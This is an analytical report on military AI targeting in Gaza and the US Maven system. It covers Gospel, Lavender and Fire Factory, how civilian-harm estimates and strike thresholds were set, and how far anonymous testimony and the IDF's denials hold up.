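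The IDF describes the Gospel's output as a suggestion of where an analyst should look. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation that drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, describes it as a recommendation to attack a target, often a suspected militant's home. Human Rights Watch found less information about how the Gospel works than about Lavender, but thinks the Gospel probably learns the same way, from a list of known examples.

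Other software has usually sorted the evidence before the Gospel suggests a target. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, described the Gospel as the last in a series of programs, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The earlier programs gather and classify intelligence. An analyst who checks a suggestion against the army's databases may therefore be comparing one program's output with another's.

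### From suggestion to flight plan

Under the IDF's published procedure, a building becomes a target once an analyst has investigated it and an intelligence officer has approved it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike it, after hearing from other staff and weighing the civilian harm expected from that strike. A building can therefore be an approved target for months without anyone having permission to bomb it.

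Testimony about the analysts' work is vaguer than testimony about Lavender. In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division with hundreds of staff. One staff member told +972 Magazine that they prepared targets automatically, followed a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth, because superiors judged them by how many they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked over each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it. The testimony doesn't include a time per target or a rejection rate, so it's hard to tell whether this was grade 2 (recommendation with investigation) or grade 3 (recommendation with signature).

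The IDF has described the goal as a "complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person", in a statement quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*. A complete match could result from a perfect program or from an analyst who agreed with everything it recommended. Mimran calls the Gospel a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, but this description doesn't show how often they do so.

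The army did say later in the war that it had rejected hundreds of targets, according to Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*. That could be a large or tiny share of the targets it considered. Rejecting a strike because hostages might be nearby also doesn't test whether the building was a military target.

Once people have approved the targets, planners use another program, Fire Factory, to calculate munition loads, rank the targets, assign thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule, according to a July 2023 Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023). Human operators vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans, an IDF official said. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean affairs, dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the 2021 fighting in Gaza.

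Fire Factory's proposals can affect who dies, even though it doesn't choose the targets. It proposes the size of the bomb, which helps determine whether one flat or a whole block collapses, and the hour of the strike, which helps determine whether the neighbours are home. A planner could check a schedule of several hundred strikes for clashes between aircraft without learning anything about the people in the buildings. If he accepted a one-ton bomb at five in the morning because the schedule had no clashes, the software would have determined much of the civilian harm.

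### Fifty a year, a hundred a day

The best-known evidence of the software's speed is a comparison by Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 operation, he said, the "machine" generated 100 new targets every day once the army had activated it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that this would be an increase of 72,900% if the army kept it up for a year, but the comparison covers only the rate of production, not how many targets anyone approved or bombed.

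Fifty a year can't have been the army's normal rate for every kind of target. +972 Magazine counts 3,400 targets struck in the war that began in December 2008, which would have taken 68 years to prepare at that rate. Kochavi may have had a slow period or a narrower class of target in mind. Many wartime targets never enter the target bank, the army's store of targets prepared in advance, because troops find and attack them the same day, as they might with a rocket launcher. Kochavi's "machine" also included the hundreds of people in the new division, not only the software.

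The strike counts show a much smaller jump. The IDF announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. Dividing +972 Magazine's totals by the length of each operation gives these averages:

| Fighting in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
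| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The pace in 2023 was about three times that of 2021 and a little over twice that of 2012, which was years before the army first used the Gospel in an operation. The bigger difference is how long the army kept going. Intelligence sources said that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it was still striking hundreds a day after a month.

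The only public total for 2023 is for strikes, not for targets produced or approved. The 15,000 may include targets that analysts prepared before the war, suggestions from the Gospel and things that troops spotted on the day, and the total doesn't separate them. It also leaves out any produced targets that were awaiting approval, rejected, or approved but never bombed.

One account gives a rough idea of how many targets had been approved. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him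 to bring down buildings.

### How many people are in the building?

Before a strike, the army also needed a collateral damage estimate. Five sources told +972 Magazine that the target file for a home included the number of civilians an attack might kill. One said the army knew "exactly" how much collateral damage there was in every home. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records, interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and found that the number was often a rough guess.

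According to 17 of those soldiers and officials, intelligence officers routinely used a simple model. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks across. It used cell tower signals to estimate how many phones were working in each sector, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that the same share remained in every building in that sector.

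In rough terms, the calculation was:

people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still there

If 16 people lived in a building before the war and the phone data suggested that 20% of the neighbourhood's residents remained, the model would estimate that about three people were inside.

Each part of this method can go wrong. A phone with a flat battery looks like a person who has left, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines. If half the people who stayed couldn't charge their phones, the estimate would be half what it should be. Phones near a boundary can also show up in the next sector. The pre-war numbers may also have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The data included population figures for the 620 blocks, and those figures matched a ten-year-old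 census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the army used the data, but it resembled press descriptions of the army's monitoring system.

Three officers told Kingsley that the model also did not account for how people crowd together in wartime. This could produce very large errors even if the phone data were perfect. For example, if 80% of people leave a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 buildings with 16 residents each, 320 remain, and the model puts about three in every building. If those 320 have gathered in eight buildings, 40 to each, the model's total for the neighbourhood is right, but its estimate for each occupied building is about 37 people too low.

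The error is larger when officers have just traced a suspect to his home. The model's figure of three is an average that includes the 92 empty buildings, but his building can't be empty, since he is in it. In this example, everyone who stayed is in a building with 40 people, so the model's estimate will leave out more than 30 of the people around him.

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a three-storey house in the Zeitoun neighbourhood on the edge of Gaza City. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family had lived there. Two brothers who survived said relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were crowded into the bottom two floors at the time of the strike. The brothers counted at least 42 dead. The IDF told Kingsley that it had been trying to destroy a tunnel.

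Most of Zeitoun's residents had left by then, so the model would have estimated that only a few people were in the house. This is the newspaper's reconstruction, not the army's own estimate for the strike. Checking the phones of the pre-war residents might not have helped either, because Gaza had lost phone reception several hours earlier, so the house could have looked empty.

### How often anyone checked

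The army had better methods for estimating civilian deaths. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of the building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly for low-ranking militants early in the war.

Spending an hour on each of 430 targets a day would take about 54 people working eight-hour shifts. The army had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, so it could probably have reassigned 54 of them by looking for fewer targets. It might still have lacked people with the right skills, and more staff would not have helped during a network outage.

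Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates of who was present but didn't always.

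Almost nobody checked the model's estimates against actual civilian deaths. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets said that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Two American military officials said that from November, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were disastrously inaccurate. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments.

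In its reply, the IDF (2025) calls this account partial and flawed. It says its methods have had "high accuracy rates" and that it adds measures such as visual surveillance when feasible. It gives no rates, and it's hard to see how it could have measured them if reviewers rarely counted the dead. It accepts that officers lacked time or resources for some checks in certain phases of the war, but argues that this was lawful because the law requires what is feasible. That may be right for a particular strike, but the army also chose how many targets to attack each day, which affected how much checking was feasible.

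### Who may risk twenty lives

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas-led fighters were still inside Israel, the military leadership issued an order that loosened the rules for strikes. Kingsley, whose colleagues verified the military orders with officers who knew their content, reports that mid-ranking officers could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, money changers and small ammunition stores, and could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more.

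The order also made "roof knocks", small warning strikes that give residents time to leave, optional, and officers said the army rarely used them after that. In 2014, Israel attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander, after two phone calls to neighbours and a roof knock, and everyone got out. On 10 October 2023, it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 relatives. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so the rules explain the difference between the two strikes better than any new way of finding targets does.

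A second order, late on 8 October, limited the total number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day. (The 2026 documentary *NAZA* makes a separate, disputed claim that commanders approved risking 500 civilians for one target.) If every strike had risked 20 people, the air force would have reached the limit after 25 strikes. At 430 targets a day, the limit allowed an average of little more than one civilian per target. Two days later the leadership removed the limit, leaving no fixed daily maximum, so every new target that software or analysts produced could add to the number of civilians at risk.

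The leadership later tightened the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those against the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, well above the usual pre-war limit.

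The IDF disputes what the number 20 meant. It first responded in December 2024, writing that its directives add restrictions to the law of war and don't replace it (IDF, 2024). A month later it added that thresholds determine how senior an officer must be to approve a strike, and that every commander must still judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. In a rebuttal of the newspaper's investigation, The Cipher Brief accepts that the army let tactical commanders authorise attacks with higher expected casualties, but objects to treating the threshold as a quota that every attack was meant to fill.

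That objection is fair, since permission to risk 20 lives isn't an instruction to do so. But some insiders describe the numbers as more than a rule about rank. One source told +972 Magazine that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every target file with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. The IDF says its procedures forbid striking by category in this way. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports that a soldier in *NAZA* said 20 became the benchmark for junior Hamas members and that these were official orders. Officers could have treated the number as enough to justify a strike even if the written rules required a separate judgement.

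The threshold matters even if the IDF's account is entirely right. If six neighbours live around the man in the flat, a more senior officer must review the strike under a limit of five, but a mid-ranking officer can approve it alone under a limit of 20. An estimate that is too low can also keep a strike from reaching the people who might have stopped it. A strike on a house with 52 people in it should have gone to a senior commander under any of these limits, but if the model's estimate was three, the strike would have fallen within even the old limit of five.

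Four officers told Kingsley that senior commanders occasionally approved attacks on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. The IDF denies authorising any attack with that expected toll if it "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". It says it did attack senior figures who were with lower-ranking militants at military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. The denial doesn't rule out an expected civilian toll above 100 when a commander had other fighters with him.

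### Software or orders?

Human orders probably explain most of the first week's pace. The IDF says it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the following month. Roughly half of the 2,687 were what the army called power targets, which include residential towers, banks, universities and government offices. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army bombed them to put civil pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said that all of the attacks had a legitimate military target. People had decided that one Hamas office in a tower could be a reason to bring the tower down, though software may have helped to find the office.

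Software probably did more to keep the bombing going after that. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its pre-war target bank within days. Commanders then put intelligence officers under intense pressure to find new targets and, according to five officers, encouraged many to propose a certain number each day. In earlier wars the air force had run short of targets at about this point. Finding tens of thousands of junior militants and their homes by hand would have been very slow, so an order to attack them would have had much less effect without programs that could search phone and address records in bulk.

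The orders were still necessary. A security official told +972 Magazine that in previous operations, superiors approved a strike on a house with an estimated five civilian deaths only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. Under those rules, if software had found the homes of 1,000 junior militants, most of the resulting target files would have been unusable. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said, "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules," according to The National (2024). He also cautioned that the IDF had given nobody independent access to its system.

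Omand's remark seems right about the decision to attack junior militants at home, but it understates the software's faults. The occupancy model could badly underestimate the number of people in a building even when officers followed the rules exactly. Still, people chose to rely on the model and kept doing so after the warnings.

Ben Daniel gives the software a much larger role in an essay that +972 Magazine published on 30 November 2026. The essay makes an argument and reports no new investigation. It calls the war a genocide, a charge Israel rejects. He argues that Israel's leaders wanted destruction on a scale that the army's existing procedures couldn't sustain, and that AI made it possible. He says AI also made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Because attacks are judged one at a time under the laws of war, he writes, an army can approve each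 strike without anyone examining the total.

His point about the total is the strongest part of the essay, and the removal of the daily cap supports it. He goes too far when he claims that Israel couldn't have killed on this scale without the software. The air force had struck 1,500 targets in the first two days, and an army can destroy a city without a file on each building. If the account of the cabinet meeting is accurate, Netanyahu was asking for roughly that. The software mattered because the army still wanted an approved target for each strike and could now produce enough of them to continue.

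### Lebanon and Iran

There is much less evidence about Lebanon. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that American AI and computing services had helped Israel track and kill many more alleged militants, more quickly, in both Gaza and Lebanon. The Israeli intelligence officer who told the AP that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years was discussing a November 2023 strike in southern Lebanon. The officer's claim, if accurate, would seem to also cover the much heavier bombing of Lebanon in autumn 2024. But it doesn't tie any particular building to the Gospel, or show how long anyone spent checking one.

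Israel would probably have had to make major changes to its Gaza method of estimating civilian deaths before using it in Lebanon. The method depended on a map of 620 sectors, pre-war population figures for each building and Israel's control of Gaza's phone networks. Israeli intelligence may have had other ways to track phones in Lebanon, but we can't assume that the errors found in Gaza also occurred there.

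IDF officials confirmed in July 2023 that the army was using AI to advance its logistical preparations for a strike on Iran, according to Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*. The same article describes Fire Factory, so it's plausible that planners used the program when Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. But the 2023 statement can't establish how they chose targets or scheduled raids in those attacks.

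Accounts of individual strikes on Iran can still show what precautions people took. Before bombing the Iranian broadcasting authority's building in Tehran, the IDF warned people on social media and by phone to leave the building and the surrounding area, according to *JUSTICE*, which defends the attack as lawful. Such warnings can save lives even when the estimate of who is inside is wrong, as it may well have been for the Malaka house.

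## How well do the accounts of Israeli practice hold up?

Most of what outsiders know about how Israeli officers checked targets comes from anonymous insiders, many of whom spoke to the same journalist, Yuval Abraham. He interviewed seven current and former members of the intelligence community for his 2023 article on the Gospel, and six officers for his 2024 article on Lavender. In September 2026 he and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian in which 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, describe the war in Gaza. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which officers also use as a unit, so "20 NAZA" means 20 expected civilian deaths.

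These groups total 37 people, but the same person may be in more than one. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the film's testimony in +972, Local Call and The Guardian. Abraham could therefore have had between 24 and 37 witnesses for the three projects. Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, quotes one witness who would rather leave identifying targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". This could be B., the officer who described the 20-second checks, because he said much the same in 2024.

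Other sources have repeated the testimony without adding evidence. RUSI relies on press investigations when it describes human checks lasting under a minute. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, a review from the American broadcaster NPR, presents as fact the film's most disputed claim, that commanders approved 500 civilian deaths for one target.

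### What other newsrooms found

Three American news organisations did their own reporting. The New York Times, which had military records as well as interviews, is the best source on the loosened rules and the crude estimates of civilian deaths, but its reporting is less relevant to whether the men on Lavender's lists were militants. The Washington Post, whose sources described weaker checks on Lavender's predictions, provides the main support for Abraham on that question. The Associated Press reported the account of the officer who blamed some mistakes on bad translations.

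Some of these people may also have talked to Abraham. But the Post's sources gave a wide range of review times, all longer than the one B. gave, so they weren't simply repeating his account.

In *+972 and Local Call*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Abraham divides his sources into whistleblowers and people who talk openly because they think everything Israel does in this war is justified. The second group has little reason to invent shortcuts they approve of, though they might exaggerate their own part. Abraham himself has strong views. He left the Intelligence Corps on conscientious grounds after a week's training, according to Screen Daily, and he and Szor describe the campaign as the intentional mass killing of civilians. This is a good reason to separate what his witnesses did from his account of Israel's motives.

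### The claim about 500 deaths

In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham says that the film-makers verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material. He was answering Raviv Drucker, an Israeli journalist who had seen the film and doubted that anyone could verify some of its claims. Drucker said that in his own reporting he had several times been unable to confirm soldiers' testimony or had found it inaccurate.

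On 11 September the IDF said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Three days later the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered an investigation into the leak of classified material used in the film. In October Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for prosecutions for both defamation and breach of official secrets, according to Libertad Digital's *Netanyahu investigará el documental 'NAZA' por "delitos graves"* (2026). A breach of official secrets requires real secrets, so the government apparently believes that at least some of the material is real, although soldiers with access to secrets can also repeat rumours.

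Only one interviewee makes the 500 claim, and the film gives no date, place or name for the target. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* translates his Hebrew as "There was an approval of, like, 500 for a single person". The English subtitle reads "There was approval once to kill 500 for one human target", which sounds much more certain. More Hebrew speakers will be able to check the subtitles after 7 December, when The Guardian plans to release the film free online, according to ABC Audio's *'NAZA' sets global streaming release for free on 'The Guardian'* (2026).

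The IDF denies the claim in full, saying it "never planned, approved or carried out" a strike in which it expected 500 civilian deaths or anything close (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’*, 2026). This denial is broader than its earlier one about tolls above 100, which covered only strikes aimed solely at one commander. A single planning document could disprove the new denial. No strike in Gaza is known to have killed hundreds of people, but commanders might have approved a strike they expected to kill that many, then cancelled it or killed fewer people than expected.

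The witness could also be honestly mistaken. According to GreatReporter, the army says intelligence staff could confuse a preliminary estimate with a final decision. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that the 500 in The New York Times was a daily limit for all strikes combined. A soldier who had heard about that order second-hand might have garbled it, though "for a single person" is an odd way to remember a daily limit. We can't choose between these explanations without knowing how he learned of the approval, and one vague sentence is not enough to establish the claim.

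Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of delegation to machines. Software may have produced the estimate, but a commander who knowingly accepted 500 deaths would have made that decision himself.

### Who was in a position to know

The IDF's main objection is that intelligence staff see only the beginning of the targeting process. On 24 September a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first, with no access to the others (i24NEWS, *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026)). A week later, after an army representative had watched the whole film in Bologna, the IDF published a ten-page response in which it made the weaker claim that the interviewees "usually refer to only limited, initial stages" (quoted in Fabian, *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’: IDF publishes full response to ‘NAZA’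 film*).

The Guardian replied the same day, 1 October. It said that the 24 included people who had worked in intelligence, operations and the final authorisation of strikes, and that its checks had included leaked classified documents and detailed verification of particular strikes. ABC Color's *El equipo de 'NAZA' habló con más de 100 fuentes* (2026) reports that the Guardian and its partners interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders directly involved in authorising attacks. None of the underlying material is public, so readers have to trust the editors.

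The Jewish Chronicle has a good answer to this. Some of the 24 may have taken part in final decisions, but that matters for the 500 claim only if the man who made that claim was one of them. The Guardian hasn't said that he was.

The objection is much weaker against testimony about identification. Checking whether a man belongs to Hamas is intelligence work, and the IDF says that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets. B. was describing his own job when he said he spent 20 seconds on a name, and he didn't need to see a commander approve the bombing to know that.

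Later stages could in principle catch a misidentified target. *The airstrikes we canceled*, a Times of Israel blog post by a reservist who worked in the air force's planning directorate, lists the steps that follow a strike request: initial planning, clearance for collateral damage, choice of munition, approval by a senior commander with legal advice, and a final decision by the aircrew. Most of these steps concern how to hit the target and who else might die. He says that intelligence targets need corroboration from two independent sources, but the Post's sources said the army had relaxed its requirements for Lavender's predictions. His job was supporting ground troops, so he may have seen little of the bombing of junior militants in their homes.

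The reservist wrote to defend the army, but he confirms an important part of the criticism. He says intelligence teams used phone signals, among other things, to estimate how many people remained in an area, though he insists that the result was neither exact nor a guess. He also says that many strikes were called off, but gives no numbers from which to calculate a rejection rate.

### The missing request for comment

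The film-makers didn't put their allegations to the IDF before the premiere, and The Times of Israel rightly criticises them for it. The army might have explained how its civilian-harm thresholds worked, and viewers could then have compared the two accounts. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency published The Guardian's statement and noted that it didn't address whether the film-makers had sought a detailed response.

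But an earlier exchange might not have settled much. In its ten pages, the army says its thresholds were "much lower" than the 200 deaths mentioned by one witness, but doesn't give them. It says it reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war. Even 900 reviews would equal only 6% of the 15,000 targets it struck in the first 35 days, though not every strike raises a concern about civilians.

The Times of Israel also objects that most speakers have no stated role and that their altered voices are hard to tell apart. The directors could probably have added pseudonyms and rough job descriptions without exposing anyone, but giving full names would have risked prosecution. According to GreatReporter, soldiers who approach the veterans' group Breaking the Silence have asked for stronger identity protection since the backlash.

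The newspaper also notes a discrepancy about Lavender. A witness in the film says the system linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, with a 15% margin of error, while Abraham's 2024 sources spoke of 37,000 people and a 10% error rate. These figures neither confirm nor refute each other, because one man can have two phones and the two error rates may come from different checks. If they did measure the same thing, the longer list would contain 9,000 to 10,500 mistakes instead of 3,700, and between a fifth and a quarter of the extra entries would be wrong. That would roughly fit B.'s account that officers lowered the cut-off.

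### Evidence with a name attached

Some evidence doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. In 2021, two years before the war, Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander who proposed a "target machine", published *The Human-Machine Team* under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. He had no wish to embarrass the army. He wrote of a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding to approve them. The book shows that a senior officer thought human approval slowed the army down. It doesn't show how he wanted to address this in any particular case, since an army can also speed up approval by adding reviewers.

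The recorded talk by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre is better evidence of a working system. The ranking he described is close to what Abraham's sources said about Lavender a year later. But he was speaking before the war, so the recording supports their account of the software, not of how little officers checked. Aviv Kochavi's interview about 100 new targets a day likewise supports the claim of speed, though as a former chief of staff he had an obvious reason to advertise it.

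The army advertised its speed during the war as well. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that Military Intelligence had tripled its target bank since the start of the war, to more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, so it must have begun with about 4,000. That fits the leaked account of the cabinet meeting at which Herzi Halevi said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. The Ynetnews article also describes staff processing a target within six minutes, but that target was a squad that a sensor had just spotted preparing to fire an anti-tank missile. Processing such a target is a different problem from finding out whether a man asleep at home is a militant.

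The IDF's official statements rule out grade 4, where the machine acts alone, but leave open whether officers investigated the names they approved. The IDF says its regulations don't permit technology to identify targets "in place of humans", and adds in its October response that AI has never "independently" selected targets. Both statements would arguably be true even if an officer accepted a name after 20 seconds.

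Evidence from the ground can show who died but often not whom Israel was aiming at. After the strike on the al-Najjar family's home on 10 October 2023, Amnesty International interviewed survivors, studied satellite images and found fragments of an American-made guidance kit. It found no indication of a military objective, according to GreatReporter. The New York Times later reported that the target of what appears to be the same strike was Shaldan al-Najjar, the Islamic Jihad commander. Without sources who know what the army intended, an investigator can mistake a strike on a commander for a strike with no specific target.

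### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025 The Guardian published an analysis of Israeli intelligence data on fighters the army believed it had killed. The analysis compared their number with Gaza's total death toll and suggested that 83% of the dead were civilians. AURDIP's *Israeli soldiers speak out on killings of Gaza civilians*, a repost of a later Guardian article, notes that the IDF disputes the analysis.

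If 83% of those killed were civilians, nearly five civilians died for every fighter. Israeli military officials have estimated two to three, according to The Times of Israel, which would make the civilian share 67% to 75%. Out of every 1,000 people killed, 170 would be fighters according to the database, and 250 to 333 according to the officials. Some of the difference could be fighters whose names Israeli intelligence never learned, and some could be civilians whom officials counted as fighters.

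Neither figure shows how often Israel misidentified its targets, because a high civilian share can also come from high thresholds for civilian harm or bad estimates of who was in the building. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the intended target and four civilians nearby. If all 100 targets are militants, 80% of the dead are civilians. If ten of the targets are civilians mistaken for militants, the share rises only to 82%. If there are no mistaken identities but each strike kills five civilians instead of four, it rises to 83%.

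Some people were killed in strikes that did not rely on a list of names. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a +972 and Local Call investigation reposted by AURDIP, cites sources who describe the army bombing vehicles fleeing an attack in case a senior Hamas figure was escaping, without specific intelligence about who was inside.

The database could also record mistakes as successes. This would happen if Lavender wrongly marked a man, an officer accepted the name and the army then listed him as a dead militant. A real test would check a random sample of the people Lavender nominated and officers approved against evidence that neither Lavender nor the officers had used, such as captured Hamas personnel records. No such test appears to be public.

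### Grading the main claims

In this table, "independently corroborated" means that a separate newsroom, a named source or a recording supports the claim, though the accounts may share some anonymous witnesses. "Contradicted" means that evidence other than a simple denial conflicts with the claim.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The army used Lavender and the Gospel in its targeting work | Admitted | The IDF describes both, but calls Lavender a database |
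| The army used numerical civilian-harm thresholds | Admitted | The IDF says they determined who had to approve a strike |
| Software ranked people by their resemblance to known militants | Independently corroborated | The recorded talk matches the insiders' account |
| Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter | Independently corroborated | The New York Times verified the order; the IDF denies that it gave blanket permission |
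| Officers accepted some names without investigating them | Independently corroborated | Abraham's and the Post's sources both describe it |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Insiders alone | Four officers gave the figure; the IDF denies that a kill list existed |
| About 10% of Lavender's names were wrong | Insiders alone | The internal check is unpublished, and a witness in *NAZA* says 15% |
| A review took 20 seconds | Insiders alone | One officer described his own work |
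| Commanders approved 500 civilian deaths for one target | Insiders alone | One witness gave no details; the IDF denies it |
| An analyst independently investigated every target | Contradicted | Witnesses in two newspaper investigations describe strikes without this step |

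## What does Maven do, and what is left to its operators?

The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven's main software, have shown the software's screens in public, but few of the people who use it to approve targets have said how closely they check them. Israeli officers, by contrast, have described how they checked targets, and most of what outsiders know about their software comes from those descriptions.

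### From drone video to a map of the war

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, starting with drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in Iraq and Afghanistan the cameras had outnumbered the analysts, and some of the footage was never watched.

Google was an early partner. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir then took over as the main contractor.

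Maven's early software struggled to recognise objects. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says these could be as small as three pixels. At one point Microsoft gave up on finer categories and had its model look only for people and vehicles. Practised analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the label "person" doesn't help anyone distinguish a fighter from a child. Manson stresses that this was an early case. The models improved, especially once the United States began helping Ukraine find Russian equipment in 2022.

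"Maven" now refers to both the Pentagon programme, which includes the models that spot objects, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that shows staff the results. Manson compares the Smart System to Google Earth for war. It displays a map covered in dots, each labelled with its coordinates, its elevation and whether it marks a friend or foe. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

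### Following one truck

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and a vision model labels the truck a missile launcher. The table shows what happens to that label in the Maven Smart System. It draws on CSIS's account of public demonstrations and on *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the Army developed the software.

| Step | What the software does | What a person clicks | What that person can see |
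|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it | Accepts or rejects the label | The image, the box and the label |
| Nomination | Carries the truck into a target workflow | Selects it as a target | The map, and any other intelligence the analyst opens |
| Weapon | Ranks the aircraft or units that could strike it | Picks one | Time to strike, distance, fuel |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses | The request and whatever the staff put with it |
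| Assessment | Shows video of the result | Judges the damage | The truck, or what remains of it |

The same person may make more than one of these clicks, and a real operation may involve others. Operators can also make them quickly. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click."

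The most important human check on the truck is probably at detection, when an analyst decides whether it is a launcher. This check is also the easiest to do well, because the analyst sees the same image the model processed, and a trained eye may need only a few seconds to see that the box is around a bus. A Lavender score gave an officer nothing comparable to look at, so a short review is less of a concern at this step than it was in Gaza. But the image may not show whether a covered truck is carrying rockets or furniture, or who is inside the warehouse.

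People later in the process depend on the analyst's click. By the time the request reaches a commander, the truck is already a target with coordinates and an assigned aircraft. Probasco notes that the system can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and clearance, so the commander may see a different screen from the analyst. CSIS doesn't explain whether the commander's screen shows that a model made the identification, or how confident the model was. Detection could therefore be grade 2 (recommendation with investigation) if the analyst studies the image, or grade 3 (recommendation with signature) if the analyst approves the identification without studying it, and the commander might not know which happened.

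The Air Force has separately tested attack-planning software against human teams. In a 2025 trial, the software took about ten seconds to produce its options and came up with roughly 30 times as many as the people did, though an Air Force general said that not all of them were workable. The Air Force reported a better result from a later trial, in which 97% of the best software's options were viable, against 48% of those from human teams, who took around 19 minutes. These trials are decent evidence for letting software propose which aircraft and bomb to use, but they don't show whether it can correctly identify a target, such as whether a truck is a launcher.

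### What the language model adds

Vision models label images, and language models work on text, including those labels. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An analyst could presumably ask which trucks had visited a warehouse after dark that month instead of watching a month of video. Palantir's tools also let staff build assistants for particular tasks and ask questions about documents they upload.

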